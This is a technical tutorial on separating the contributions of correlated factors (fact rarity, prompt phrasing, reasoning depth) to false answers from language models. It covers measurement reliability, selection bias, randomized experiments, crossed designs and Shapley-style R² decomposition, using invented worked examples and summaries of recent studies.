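rarity: (0.418 − 0.669 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.669²) ≈ 0.27

depth: (0.40 − 0.669 × 0.418) / (1 − 0.669²) ≈ 0.22

Rarity's coefficient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, and depth now has a coefficient of 0.22 even though it has no effect. This happens because the noisy score captures only part of true rarity, and depth is correlated with the part it misses. The problem is worse when depth is helpful, because the sign of its coefficient can change.

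| Reliability of rarity | No-effect case: rarity | No-effect case: depth | Helpful-depth case: rarity | Helpful-depth case: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.48 | −0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.33 | +0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.22 | +0.15 |

If the measure of rarity has a reliability below about 0.8, deeper reasoning can seem to increase falsity when it actually reduces it, even after the team controls for measured rarity. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, and it makes the wrong estimate look more certain. With 10,000 graded answers and a reliability of 0.7, the estimated effect of depth would be 0.22 when the true effect is zero, and that estimate would be about 19 standard errors from zero.

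Noise in the other measurements distorts the coefficients less. If the phrasing ratings had a reliability of 0.7, phrasing's coefficient would fall from 0.3 to 0.25, and the other coefficients would not change because phrasing is uncorrelated with the other factors. Random errors in the falsity grades shrink all the standardised coefficients by the same proportion, which preserves their ranking.

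A popularity proxy with a reliability of 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.84 with true rarity. That is higher than the 0.76 that Mozafari and colleagues found for page views, so 0.7 is not a pessimistic figure. The three correlations from Zhang and colleagues give a rougher estimate. If their three measures all reflected one underlying popularity and had independent errors, the reliabilities would be about 0.53 for text frequency, 0.32 for the number of facts and 0.21 for page views. Zhang and colleagues think the measures capture partly different things, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a team with one proxy should worry about its reliability.

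If the team knows the reliability, it can correct for the noise. Dividing rarity's two observed correlations by 0.837 restores 0.50 and 0.8, and a regression on the restored values gives depth a coefficient of 0 again. Teams usually estimate reliability by measuring the same thing twice, for example with two independent raters or counts from two halves of the corpus, and correlating the results. This misses any error that both measurements share. The correction also assumes that the noise is unrelated to everything else, which is doubtful for page views. A cautious team would repeat the regression at several plausible reliabilities and check whether the sign of depth's coefficient stays the same.

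### Checking rival predictors

An unmeasured factor is the extreme case of unreliable measurement, with a reliability of zero. The team should list other plausible causes that are correlated with its factors and test whether its results still hold after accounting for them. Lu and colleagues give a good example of how to do this.

The suspected cause is relational linearity, meaning how well a single linear formula converts a model's internal representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. The relation between a landmark and its country is highly linear, while the relation between a company and its chief executive is much less linear. Across 15 relations, with 200 invented subjects each, the correlation between linearity and hallucination rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. Inventing the subjects also kept their rarity nearly constant. A search of Wikipedia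 and Wikidata flagged only 5 of the 3,000 questions for a possible match with a real entity.

Linearity and hallucination might be correlated only because some kinds of question are longer or contain names that sound more real. Lu and colleagues controlled for four measures of length, one at a time, and the partial correlation stayed at about 0.68. They then had a language model rate every invented name on five scales, including how real and how fictional it sounded, without giving it the answers or the linearity scores. When they controlled for each rating in turn, the partial correlation was between 0.67 and 0.70.

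The number of possible answers is a more serious competing explanation. There are only a few continents, so a model can easily guess one, and relations with few answers may also be easier to fit with a linear formula. Lu and colleagues measured the range of answers from a published dataset because using the models' outputs would have mixed the control with the outcome. Linearity remained statistically significant under five of six versions of this control. The exception was the effective number of answers, which gives common answers more weight than rare ones and explained more than any other control when linearity was left out. Adding linearity to the regression with this control raised adjusted R² (R² with a penalty for extra predictors) only from 0.614 to 0.646 (p = 0.09).

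The controls make length and odd-sounding names unlikely explanations, but the range of answers remains a possible one. With only 15 relations, Lu and colleagues had to enter most controls separately, so the results don't show that linearity would still be associated with hallucination if all the controls were entered together. They also note that they could not observe how often each relation occurs in the training data. This is a form of rarity that could plausibly affect both linearity and hallucination.

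### Grading and sampling the answers

The falsity grades need checking as well. Lu and colleagues used a language model as the grader, and it agreed with human labels on all 200 answers they checked about invented subjects, but on only 83% of 120 answers about real ones. Random disagreement is tolerable, but a grader that relies on its own memory will probably make more mistakes on rare facts, which could distort the coefficient for rarity in either direction.

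A single grade can also hide different kinds of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on what the model knows about the subject from those that do not. The second kind made up 94% of answers about the least viewed subjects and 34% about the most viewed, while the first kind rose from 1% to 14%. Rarity would therefore get positive blame for the second kind and negative blame for the first. If the two kinds differ in how much harm they do, the team should analyse them separately.

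Then there is the choice of which answers to include. Teams often start from a file of complaints or incidents, which contains only failures. Suppose, in another invented example, that rare facts and misleading prompts each occur in 20% of cases, independently of each other, and that either one is enough to produce a false answer. Nothing else does. Out of 1,000 prompts:

| | Misleading prompt | Neutral prompt |
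|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | 40 false | 160 false |
| Common fact | 160 false | 640 safe |

Among all 1,000 prompts, 20% of both the rare-fact and the common-fact questions are misleading. Among the 360 false answers, 20% of the rare-fact questions are misleading, but 100% of the common-fact ones are, because the model gets a common fact wrong only when the prompt is misleading. The correlation between rare facts and misleading prompts is therefore zero in the full data but −0.8 among the failures. A team that looked only at the failures might wrongly conclude that people who ask about obscure subjects word their questions more carefully.

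A file of failures also can't show what makes failure more likely, because it contains no safe answers for comparison. The team has to sample those from the same traffic. If failures are rare, it can keep all of them and a known fraction of the safe answers, then weight the safe answers it keeps to compensate. In this example, it could keep 64 of the 640 safe answers and count each one ten times.

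Leaving out refusals is a similar kind of selection. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning led models to attempt more answers, and so to hallucinate more. If the team drops refusals, its analysis misses this way that depth leads to false answers, and the questions that remain at high and low depth are no longer comparable. It is better to keep refusals as a separate outcome and report their rate at each depth.

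### Checking the correlations

Once the table is complete, the team can check how strongly the factors are correlated, starting with a correlation matrix. The matrix here also includes each factor's variance inflation factor (VIF).

| Factor | Rarity | Phrasing | Depth | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.78 |
| Phrasing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Depth | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 2.78 |

For two correlated factors, the variance inflation factor (VIF) adds nothing to their correlation. It becomes useful when a factor overlaps with several others. Suppose a team records reasoning tokens, answer tokens and total tokens, and the first two are independent and equally variable. The total correlates with each of them at only 0.71, but together they determine it exactly, so its VIF is infinite and no regression can separate the three effects.

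The VIF also shows how much more data the team needs because of the correlation. The standard error of a coefficient is roughly the square root of (residual variance × VIF / number of answers). In the helpful-depth case, the residual variance is 1 − 0.298 = 0.702. The team needs about 188 answers for depth's coefficient of −0.2 to be 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If rarity and depth were uncorrelated and the residual variance were the same, it would need about 68. Both numbers are minimums, because the estimate is as likely to come out too small as too large, so it will miss the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the team needs about 383 answers, compared with 138 without the correlation.

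Measurement error can lower the VIF while making the coefficients misleading, so a low VIF does not show that the coefficients can be trusted. For example, when rarity's reliability is 0.7, its measured correlation with depth falls to 0.669 and the VIF drops from 2.78 to 1.81.

The last check is to drop one factor at a time and see which coefficients change. In the helpful-depth case, dropping phrasing changes nothing. Dropping rarity or depth makes the other's coefficient equal to its plain correlation with falsity, and dropping rarity therefore reverses the sign of depth's coefficient. A change like this shows that the factors overlap and that the choice of factors matters, but the team can't use it to decide which version is right, because that depends on the causal question.

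In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict how long people look at each word while reading. Predictions from a model's internal layers often fit better than those from its last layer. To find which words benefited most from using internal layers, they ran a regression with word length, word frequency and several other predictors. Longer words clearly benefited more, with a coefficient 52 times its standard error. The coefficient for frequency was slightly positive and just short of significance (p = 0.054).

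But long words tend to be uncommon, and in these data length and frequency correlate at −0.7. When Kuribayashi and colleagues dropped length from the regression, frequency's coefficient became strongly and significantly negative, so rare words now seemed to benefit most. Too little data can't explain the reversal, because frequency's standard error was already as small as length's, at 0.007. Rare words do benefit more on average, but rarity makes little difference among words of equal length. The paper's main text says that the gains go to "less frequent, longer words", which is true as a description but could be misread to mean that each property contributes separately.

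## Separating the factors by experiment

The most reliable way to remove collinearity is to set the factors independently. Suppose the team randomly assigns a reasoning budget to each question. Questions about obscure facts are then no more likely to get long reasoning than questions about familiar ones, so rarity and reasoning depth are uncorrelated except by chance. Random assignment also removes the correlation between depth and unmeasured causes, which regression cannot do.

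To separate two correlated factors, the team needs to set only one of them. If it assigns budgets at random, it can leave rarity as it is, although rarity's coefficient may still include the effects of things that go with it, such as specialist subject matter. Of the three factors, prompts are the easiest to set, reasoning length is harder, and training data is the hardest.

### Setting how often a model sees a fact

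In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed what models saw in training and measured the effect on their answers. They studied errors that models make despite having the information they need. In one example, a model had to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was on Warner Bros. Records and not associated with the All-Stars. That rules out Clapton, but the model chose him anyway, perhaps because its training text linked him more strongly with the label.

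To test this explanation, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. One member of each pair appeared often with institution B and rarely with institution F, and the other had the reverse pattern. A "dose" controlled the imbalance. At dose 0, each institution appeared in 2 of a person's 40 sentences. At dose 1, the favoured institution appeared in 28 and the other still in 2. The remaining sentences were neutral. For each dose, they started with the same existing model and trained its last four blocks of layers on the sentences.

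The test prompts gave short biographies of both people and asked which one fitted a description. The description mentioned an institution that appeared in both biographies, so only the other facts could settle the answer. The outcome is how much more the model leaned towards the wrong person when the description mentioned the institution paired with that person in training than when it mentioned the one paired with the right person.

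| Model | Dose 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 |

These are differences in average log-probability per token. Ministral's 0.564 means mentioning the misleading institution multiplied the wrong name's per-token advantage by about 1.76, compared with 1.07 for Llama. Each figure averages three runs with different random seeds, and the trend was upward in all nine combinations of model and seed. Since only the training sentences differed between doses, this is good evidence that training frequency can cause errors even when the prompt contains everything needed for the right answer.

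Tong and colleagues limit their causal claim to continued training, because they did not reconstruct the models' original training data. A few thousand sentences at the end of training may well have a different effect from the same sentences scattered among trillions of words. The experiment also doesn't vary rarity as the running example defines it. There were 40 sentences about each invented person, and the dose changed which associations those sentences contained. A direct test would vary how many sentences state a fact and then ask the model for that fact.

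### Rewording and resampling

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next. An experiment on phrasing therefore has to measure how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of wording and random sampling on four models' answers to about 400 questions from three benchmarks. They wrote seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers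 could rarely differ in correctness.

These rates also determine how much of the variance comes from sampling and how much from wording. If an answer is correct with probability p, two independent answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the variance in correctness, p(1 − p), is half the disagreement rate. For Qwen-3 8B, sampling contributes a variance of 0.033 within a question, and sampling and wording together contribute 0.086. The difference, 0.053, comes from wording, which accounts for about 62% of the variance in correctness among answers to the same question.

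This does not necessarily conflict with Calderon and colleagues, who found no significant effect of rewording in 104 tests, because a wording that helps on some questions and hurts on others can change many individual answers without changing average accuracy. A team needs the average effect to predict whether a new prompt template will reduce the overall error rate, but to investigate why a particular question failed, it needs to know how much the answers to that question vary.

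Neither study varied phrasing as the running example does, by changing what a question presupposes. Faghih and colleagues deliberately preserved each question's assumptions. To measure the effect of presupposition, a team would write neutral and leading versions of every question, reword each version several ways, and sample several answers to each rewording. If presupposition has an effect, the leading versions should produce more false answers than the neutral ones, by a margin that ordinary rewording can't explain.

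Phrasing experiments also need a placebo edit, because any edit can make a model's answers worse. In a separate test on 91 questions that a Llama model had at first got wrong, Tong and colleagues blanked out particular phrases by replacing their internal representation with an average one.

| Phrase blanked out | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| The phrase favouring the wrong answer | 52.4% |
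| The phrase favouring the right answer | 15.4% |
| Both phrases | 25.9% |
| Two unrelated phrases of the same lengths | 27.7% |

Blanking out both phrases lowered the model's performance by 12 percentage points, but blanking out two unrelated phrases lowered it by 10. Most of the loss therefore probably came from the blanking itself, and the 12-point drop is only weak evidence that the two phrases together helped the model.

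### Comparing reasoning lengths within a question

Long reasoning is correlated with errors partly because hard questions get more of it. One way to control for this is to run the same question many times and compare the error rates of the longer and shorter attempts. The question's rarity and phrasing are the same in every attempt, so they can't explain any difference in error rates.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, applied this method to ten reasoning models. They used 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions, with 16 reasoning traces per question from each model. They subtracted the average length for each question from the length of each trace, did the same with correctness, and correlated what remained. They dropped questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, since those have no variation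 in correctness to explain.

For most models, longer attempts at a question were less accurate. Attempts in which a larger share of the text rechecked earlier steps were usually less accurate too, although Claude 3.7 showed the opposite pattern in mathematics. The most consistent predictor of accuracy was the share of reasoning steps that belonged to abandoned approaches. A higher share went with lower accuracy in all ten models and both sets of questions.

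This contradicts the helpful-depth case only if the extra length caused the errors. Subtracting question averages removes differences between questions, but attempts at the same question can still differ in other ways. As Wang's puzzle results suggested, an attempt may be long because it is already failing. For most models, the 16 traces also came from four temperature settings. Temperature controls the randomness of the sampling and could affect both length and accuracy.

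Feng and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they sampled 64 answers per problem and kept the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps. This raised accuracy on 30 competition problems by roughly 5–13% over a random choice. They present this as causal evidence, but they only selected among finished answers and did not change any of them. Selecting by a property that was only correlated with correct answers would work just as well.

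The second test is an intervention. Feng and colleagues cut off 240 failed mathematics traces, each at the end of an abandoned approach, and had the model continue each one eight times. They repeated this with the abandoned approach deleted, and again with it replaced by a short summary.

| Model and abandoned approach | Kept | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
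| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the abandoned approach raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points, so these passages were still misleading the models after the models had abandoned them. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary traces, because every trace in the test had failed and may have contained unusually harmful detours. The test also doesn't show that a smaller reasoning budget would help, because the models could reason at any length after each deletion.

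Other experiments control the depth of reasoning more directly. When Gekhman and colleagues switched reasoning on, models recalled simple facts better. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* took mathematics problems that four models had answered correctly, interrupted the reasoning partway through, and made the models answer at once. In six of eight model-benchmark pairs, at least half of the answers needed only the first step of the reasoning. This measure tends to understate how much reasoning is needed, because it counts the earliest point at which a forced answer is right, even if that answer was a lucky guess. It also covers only correct answers, so it shows that much reasoning is unnecessary on questions a model can answer, but not how often reasoning leads to a correct answer that the model would otherwise have missed.

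### How the effect of length varies

A single coefficient for depth averages over models and questions that may respond differently. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, the longest answers were far less accurate for some models but not for others. That comparison pools different questions, so part of the difference between models may reflect how each one lengthens its reasoning on hard questions.

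*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning lengths within each question for three sizes of Qwen3. Length mattered mainly on questions the model answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and fell when reasoning was much shorter or longer. Length made little difference on questions the model nearly always got right or wrong.

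Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since accuracy on a question can't rise much if it is already 95%. The pattern also explains an apparent disagreement with Feng and colleagues, who found the strongest correlations on harder mathematics questions. Their difficulty ratings came from people, and a strong model may get a question right half the time even if people find it hard.

Averages can hide these differences. Faghih and colleagues turned on the built-in reasoning of six Qwen3 models and tested them on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exams. Accuracy fell by 3 points on average, but the models became more reliable across different wordings on 25% of questions and less reliable on 32%. A regression on such data could give depth a coefficient near zero even though reasoning changed reliability on more than half the questions.

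### Crossing prompts with models

An experiment can vary several factors at once by testing every combination. In a crossed design of models and prompts, every model receives every prompt equally often, so the two factors are uncorrelated by construction and the variance has no cross term. With repeated samples in each combination, the score splits into separate parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + sampling noise

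The interaction is whatever a particular model does with a particular prompt that the two separate effects don't predict.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 10 prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle. They sampled each model-prompt combination 100 times, for 12,000 responses in all. They counted the ideas and used an automated scorer to rate their originality.

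| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Both columns describe the same responses, so the importance of prompts depends heavily on the outcome being measured. It also depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Four of the ten were minor variations on the basic instruction, such as a paraphrase or added spelling errors, and these scored about the same as the original. With only those four, the prompts' share of originality would have been close to zero. None of the ten asked for a particular number of ideas, and a prompt that asked for exactly 20 would probably have raised the 4.2% considerably.

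The choice of prompts affects the models' share too. When the prompt told each model that it was the most creative person on the planet, the variance between models was 0.112, compared with 0.037 under the basic instruction. Grok 4.1 ranked first with this prompt and as low as 11th with others.

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) used a crossed design to study harm, giving each of 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models. Three language models, including two of the 11, rated the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Differences among prompts explained 25.8% of the variance in combined risk, and differences among models explained 13.9%. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the remaining 60.3% mixes the interaction between prompt and model with sampling noise. Sampling a second answer for even some of the prompt-model pairs would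 have begun to separate the two.

The 25.8% and the 36.4% measure different things, although both papers call the factor "prompt". Haase and colleagues changed the instructions for a single task, while the SHARP prompts differed in subject as well as wording. A team that read the SHARP figure as the effect of wording alone would blame wording for differences between subjects.

Crossed designs can also show that a comparison between models is unreliable. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models, using ten random seeds and 30 versions of the surrounding instructions. For each model and question, they added the standard deviations due to seeds and to wording, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases. The sum overstates the combined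 noise by design, so a less conservative formula would flag fewer cases. Still, a single answer from one of those models would be weak evidence of how its values compare with those of the others.

### What random assignment does to the shares

In the invented helpful-depth case, rarity and depth correlate at 0.8 in live traffic. Suppose the coefficients describe real effects and the team assigns depth at random, keeping its average and spread the same. The model still responds to each factor as it did, but obscure facts no longer get extra reasoning.

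| Helpful-depth case (invented) | Live traffic | Depth set by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of rarity and depth | 0.8 | 0 |
| Change in falsity per unit of rarity, ignoring depth | +0.44 | +0.60 |
| Change in falsity per unit of depth, ignoring rarity | +0.28 | −0.20 |
| Explained variance | 0.298 | 0.49 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.702 | 0.702 |

The units are the standard deviations from live traffic. A simple plot of falsity against reasoning length now correctly slopes downward. The explained variance rises to 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.49 because the cross term of −0.192 has disappeared. Extra reasoning had been preventing some of the errors on obscure facts, and the lottery removes that protection. The total variance rises by the same amount, from 1 to 1.192, so R² is 0.49/1.192, or about 0.41.

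With no cross term left to assign, the shares of explained variance are 73% for rarity, 18% for phrasing and 8% for depth. It's tempting to treat these as the true shares that the correlation had been hiding, but they also depend on the lottery. If the team tries a wider range of budgets, depth receives more of the blame:

| Spread of depth in the lottery | Rarity | Phrasing | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
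| Half as wide as in live traffic | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| The same as in live traffic | 73% | 18% | 8% |
| Twice as wide as in live traffic | 59% | 15% | 26% |

One unit of extra depth lowers falsity by 0.2 in every row. A variance share therefore depends on both the mechanism and the distribution of inputs, part of which the experimenter chooses. Lewontin made the same point about local analysis, but the locality is easy to see here because the team created it. Readers can learn little from a published share without knowing the range over which each factor varied.

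The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing depth, which the team needs to know to choose a reasoning budget. It doesn't show how to divide the variance of the live service, where obscure facts still get longer reasoning and the cross term is still −0.192.

### Unnatural combinations

Random assignment creates combinations that seldom occur on their own, and models may behave oddly in them. For example, if rarity and reasoning depth are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, only about 1 in 740 answers about facts one standard deviation rarer than average comes with reasoning more than one standard deviation shorter than average. Under random assignment, about 1 in 6 does. The estimated effect of depth then relies heavily on cases that users almost never meet, and it will be misleading for ordinary traffic if the effect is nonlinear.

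A smaller intervention reduces this problem. The team can randomly choose some questions on which to allow the model about half or twice its normal amount of reasoning, and leave the rest unchanged, instead of drawing budgets from the full range. Depth is on a log scale, so halving and doubling are shifts of equal size. The shifts are independent of rarity, and most answers stay close to conditions that occur naturally. However, smaller shifts give less precise estimates, so the team needs more answers to detect the same effect.

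Depth is also hard to set exactly, because a budget is often only an upper limit and the model may stop well before it. The team should therefore compare answers by the budget it assigned, not by the number of tokens the model used. Suppose that raising the budget by one unit increases actual depth by half a unit and lowers falsity by 0.1. Dividing −0.1 by 0.5 gives the effect of depth, −0.2 per unit, provided that the budget affects falsity only through depth. That condition would fail if, for instance, a tight budget cut the model off before it could state its answer.

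Training a model to reason for longer or shorter can also change the quality of its reasoning. When He et al. rewarded Qwen3-4B for short answers, the answers became shorter at first but later grew again, mainly because the wrong ones became longer and often incoherent. Rewarding length produced longer answers, but the extra text was increasingly repetitive. Anyone who compared these models with the original to measure the effect of depth would also be measuring the effect of damaged reasoning.

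### Factors that a closed model keeps out of reach

A team that uses a commercial model through an interface can rewrite its prompts and often choose a level of reasoning effort, but it usually can't alter the original training data. It could run the frequency experiment on an open model instead, but the size of the effect may not carry over to the commercial one. In the threefold replication by Tong and colleagues, the trend with dose was about ten times as steep in Ministral as in Llama. The team could also ask about invented subjects, as Lu and colleagues did. Facts about these subjects have a known frequency of zero, but they don't provide a range of frequencies. Adding documents to the prompt may be a useful repair, but it measures the effect of having the text available, not of having trained on it.

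Even repeated sampling can be difficult. Nguyen and Ahmad could set the random seed for OpenAI's models but not for Claude. They ran Claude at fully deterministic settings, so its measured seed variation was zero on every question, which they treat as a lower bound. Companies can also update a hosted model without notice. If a team tests short reasoning in May and long reasoning in July, it may mistake the effect of an update for an effect of reasoning length. Running all the conditions in random order over the same days prevents this.

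What a company calls a "model" also has several parts. Haase and colleagues note that their model factor includes architecture, training, default settings, hidden instructions and the provider's serving system. A crossed design can show that switching providers would change the outcome, but not which of these parts is responsible. The same limit applies to incidents that have already happened. The team can rerun the questions under new conditions if the same version is still available. Once the provider has retired it, the team has only the logs, in which rarity and depth still rise together.

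## Splitting explained variance in a linear regression

A team that can't run experiments can still divide R² among its factors, but it has to choose a rule. In the helpful-depth case, the common rules all give phrasing the same share, but depth's share ranges from −0.056 to 0.0784 of the variance in falsity, depending on the rule.

Most of the rules start from the R² of a regression on each subset of the factors:

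| Factors in the regression (helpful-depth case, invented) | R² |
|---|---|
| Rarity | 0.1936 |
| Depth | 0.0784 |
| Phrasing | 0.0900 |
| Rarity and depth | 0.2080 |
| Rarity and phrasing | 0.2836 |
| Depth and phrasing | 0.1684 |
| All three | 0.2980 |

In a regression on one factor, R² is the square of that factor's correlation with falsity, so rarity alone explains 0.44² = 0.1936 of the variance. Phrasing is uncorrelated with the other two factors, so adding it to any regression raises R² by 0.09. Every method below therefore assigns it 0.09, and the methods differ only in how they divide the 0.208 that rarity and depth explain together.

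### Unique and common parts

A factor's first-in contribution is the R² of a regression on that factor alone, and its last-in contribution is the increase in R² when it is added to a regression that already includes all the other factors. Rarity has a first-in contribution of 0.1936 and a last-in contribution of 0.208 − 0.0784 = 0.1296. Depth has a first-in contribution of 0.0784 and a last-in contribution of 0.208 − 0.1936 = 0.0144.

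Neither set of contributions adds up to the full R² of 0.298. With phrasing included, the first-in contributions total 0.362 because they count the overlap between rarity and depth twice. The last-in contributions total 0.234 because they leave the overlap out.

Commonality analysis reports the overlap separately. Rarity's unique part is 0.1296, depth's is 0.0144, and the common part is the remaining 0.064 of the 0.208. This describes the data accurately but doesn't determine how to divide the 0.064 between the two factors. The common part can also be negative, so it isn't literally variance that two factors share. If depth's coefficient were −0.4 instead of −0.2, rarity and depth would explain 0.136 together, and their unique parts would be 0.1296 and 0.0576. The common part would then be −0.051, because each factor would explain more when added to the other than it would alone.

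The team could instead enter the factors in a fixed order and credit each one with the explained variance it adds. If rarity enters first, rarity gets 0.1936 and depth gets 0.0144. If depth enters first, depth gets 0.0784 and rarity gets 0.1296. Both divisions add up to 0.208, but each factor's share depends on the order. Grömping considers this acceptable only in the rare cases where the factors have a natural order.

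In the running example, if rarity causes the long reasoning, it is natural to enter rarity first, which gives it a share of the variance equal to the square of its total effect, 0.44² = 0.1936. If the subject matter causes both rarity and long reasoning, there is no good reason to put rarity first.

### Averaging over all orders: the Shapley share (LMG)

Without a natural order, the team can average over all of them. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed this in a 1980 textbook, and the method is often called LMG after their initials. Three factors can enter in six orders:

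| Order of entry | Rarity adds | Phrasing adds | Depth adds | Weight in LMG | Weight in PMVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity, phrasing, depth | 0.1936 | 0.09 | 0.0144 | 1/6 | 54% |
| Rarity, depth, phrasing | 0.1936 | 0.09 | 0.0144 | 1/6 | 9% |
| Phrasing, rarity, depth | 0.1936 | 0.09 | 0.0144 | 1/6 | 27% |
| Phrasing, depth, rarity | 0.1296 | 0.09 | 0.0784 | 1/6 | 3% |
| Depth, phrasing, rarity | 0.1296 | 0.09 | 0.0784 | 1/6 | 3% |
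| Depth, rarity, phrasing | 0.1296 | 0.09 | 0.0784 | 1/6 | 4% |

Rarity precedes depth in half of the orders, so its LMG share is (0.1936 + 0.1296)/2 = 0.1616. Depth's share is (0.0144 + 0.0784)/2 = 0.0464. For p factors, the formula is:

LMG share of factor j = (1/p!) × the sum, over all p! orders, of [R² with j and the factors before it − R² with only the factors before it]

With two factors, the formula reduces to a simple expression in the coefficients and the correlation ρ. Since x₁ has a correlation of β₁ + β₂ρ with the outcome, entering it first explains

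(β₁ + β₂ρ)² = β₁² + 2β₁β₂ρ + β₂²ρ²

The two factors together explain β₁² + 2β₁β₂ρ + β₂². Subtracting what x₂ explains when it enters first, β₂² + 2β₁β₂ρ + β₁²ρ², leaves what x₁ adds last:

β₁²(1 − ρ²)

The average of the first-in and last-in contributions is

LMG₁ = β₁² + β₁β₂ρ + ½(β₂² − β₁²)ρ²

Each factor gets its squared coefficient plus half of the cross term, and the factor with the larger squared coefficient transfers some of its share to the other. In the helpful-depth case, rarity gets 0.36 − 0.096 − 0.1024 = 0.1616 and depth gets 0.04 − 0.096 + 0.1024 = 0.0464. Without the transfer of 0.1024, depth's share would be negative.

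The transfer grows with the correlation, and at a correlation of 1 the two shares are equal. Grömping considers the equal split reasonable because perfect correlation leaves no information about which factor matters. At lower correlations, Grömping sees the transfer as a precaution because the causal structure is unknown.

LMG applies the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group of players earns together. The players are the factors, and the value function assigns each subset of factors its R². *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) notes that the 1980 textbook proposed the Shapley value only implicitly. Other researchers have reinvented the method many times, so it may also appear as hierarchical partitioning, general dominance or Shapley value regression.

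The game theorist Lloyd Shapley described his value as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025) quote this line in the slides for *Importance measures with dependent inputs*. In a regression, the corresponding ignorance is about which factors cause which, so equal weights are easiest to defend when the team knows little about how the factors affect one another.

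### Letting the data weight the orders: PMVD

The economist Barry Feldman developed proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) to satisfy the exclusion property: a factor with a zero coefficient gets a zero share. It averages the same contributions as LMG but gives more weight to orders that explain most of the variance early. The weight of an order is proportional to

L = 1 / (the R² still missing after the first factor × the R² still missing after the second × …)

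where the product stops before the last factor, after which nothing is missing. For the order rarity, phrasing, depth, the missing amounts are 0.298 − 0.1936 = 0.1044 and 0.0144, so L is about 665. For depth, phrasing, rarity, they are 0.2196 and 0.1296, and L is only about 35. Dividing each L by the total for all six orders, about 1,228, gives the weights in the table.

The orders with rarity before depth have a combined weight of 0.9. Rarity's share is therefore 0.9 × 0.1936 + 0.1 × 0.1296 = 0.1872, and depth's is 0.9 × 0.0144 + 0.1 × 0.0784 = 0.0208.

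With two factors, only the amount missing after the first factor matters. If x₁ enters first, that amount is β₂²(1 − ρ²), and if x₂ enters first, it is β₁²(1 − ρ²). The factor 1 − ρ² cancels, so the order that starts with x₁ has the weight

w = β₁² / (β₁² + β₂²)

Multiplying x₁'s first-in contribution by w and its last-in contribution by 1 − w gives

PMVD₁ = w(β₁² + 2β₁β₂ρ + β₂²ρ²) + (1 − w)β₁²(1 − ρ²)

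The terms in ρ² cancel, because wβ₂² equals (1 − w)β₁². What remains is

PMVD₁ = β₁² + w × 2β₁β₂ρ

PMVD thus splits the cross term in proportion to the squared coefficients, while LMG splits it equally and then transfers part of one factor's share to the other. Rarity's squared coefficient is 0.36 and depth's is 0.04, so PMVD assigns rarity 90% of the −0.192 cross term. If a factor's coefficient is zero, its squared coefficient and its portion of the cross term are both zero, so its share is zero.

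*A Theory of Attribution* (Feldman, 2007) treats each order's weight as the probability that the order correctly ranks the factors by importance. A factor's share of R² then equals the probability that it is the most important one. For example, the orders that begin with rarity have a combined weight of about 63%, and rarity's 0.1872 is about 63% of the R² of 0.298.

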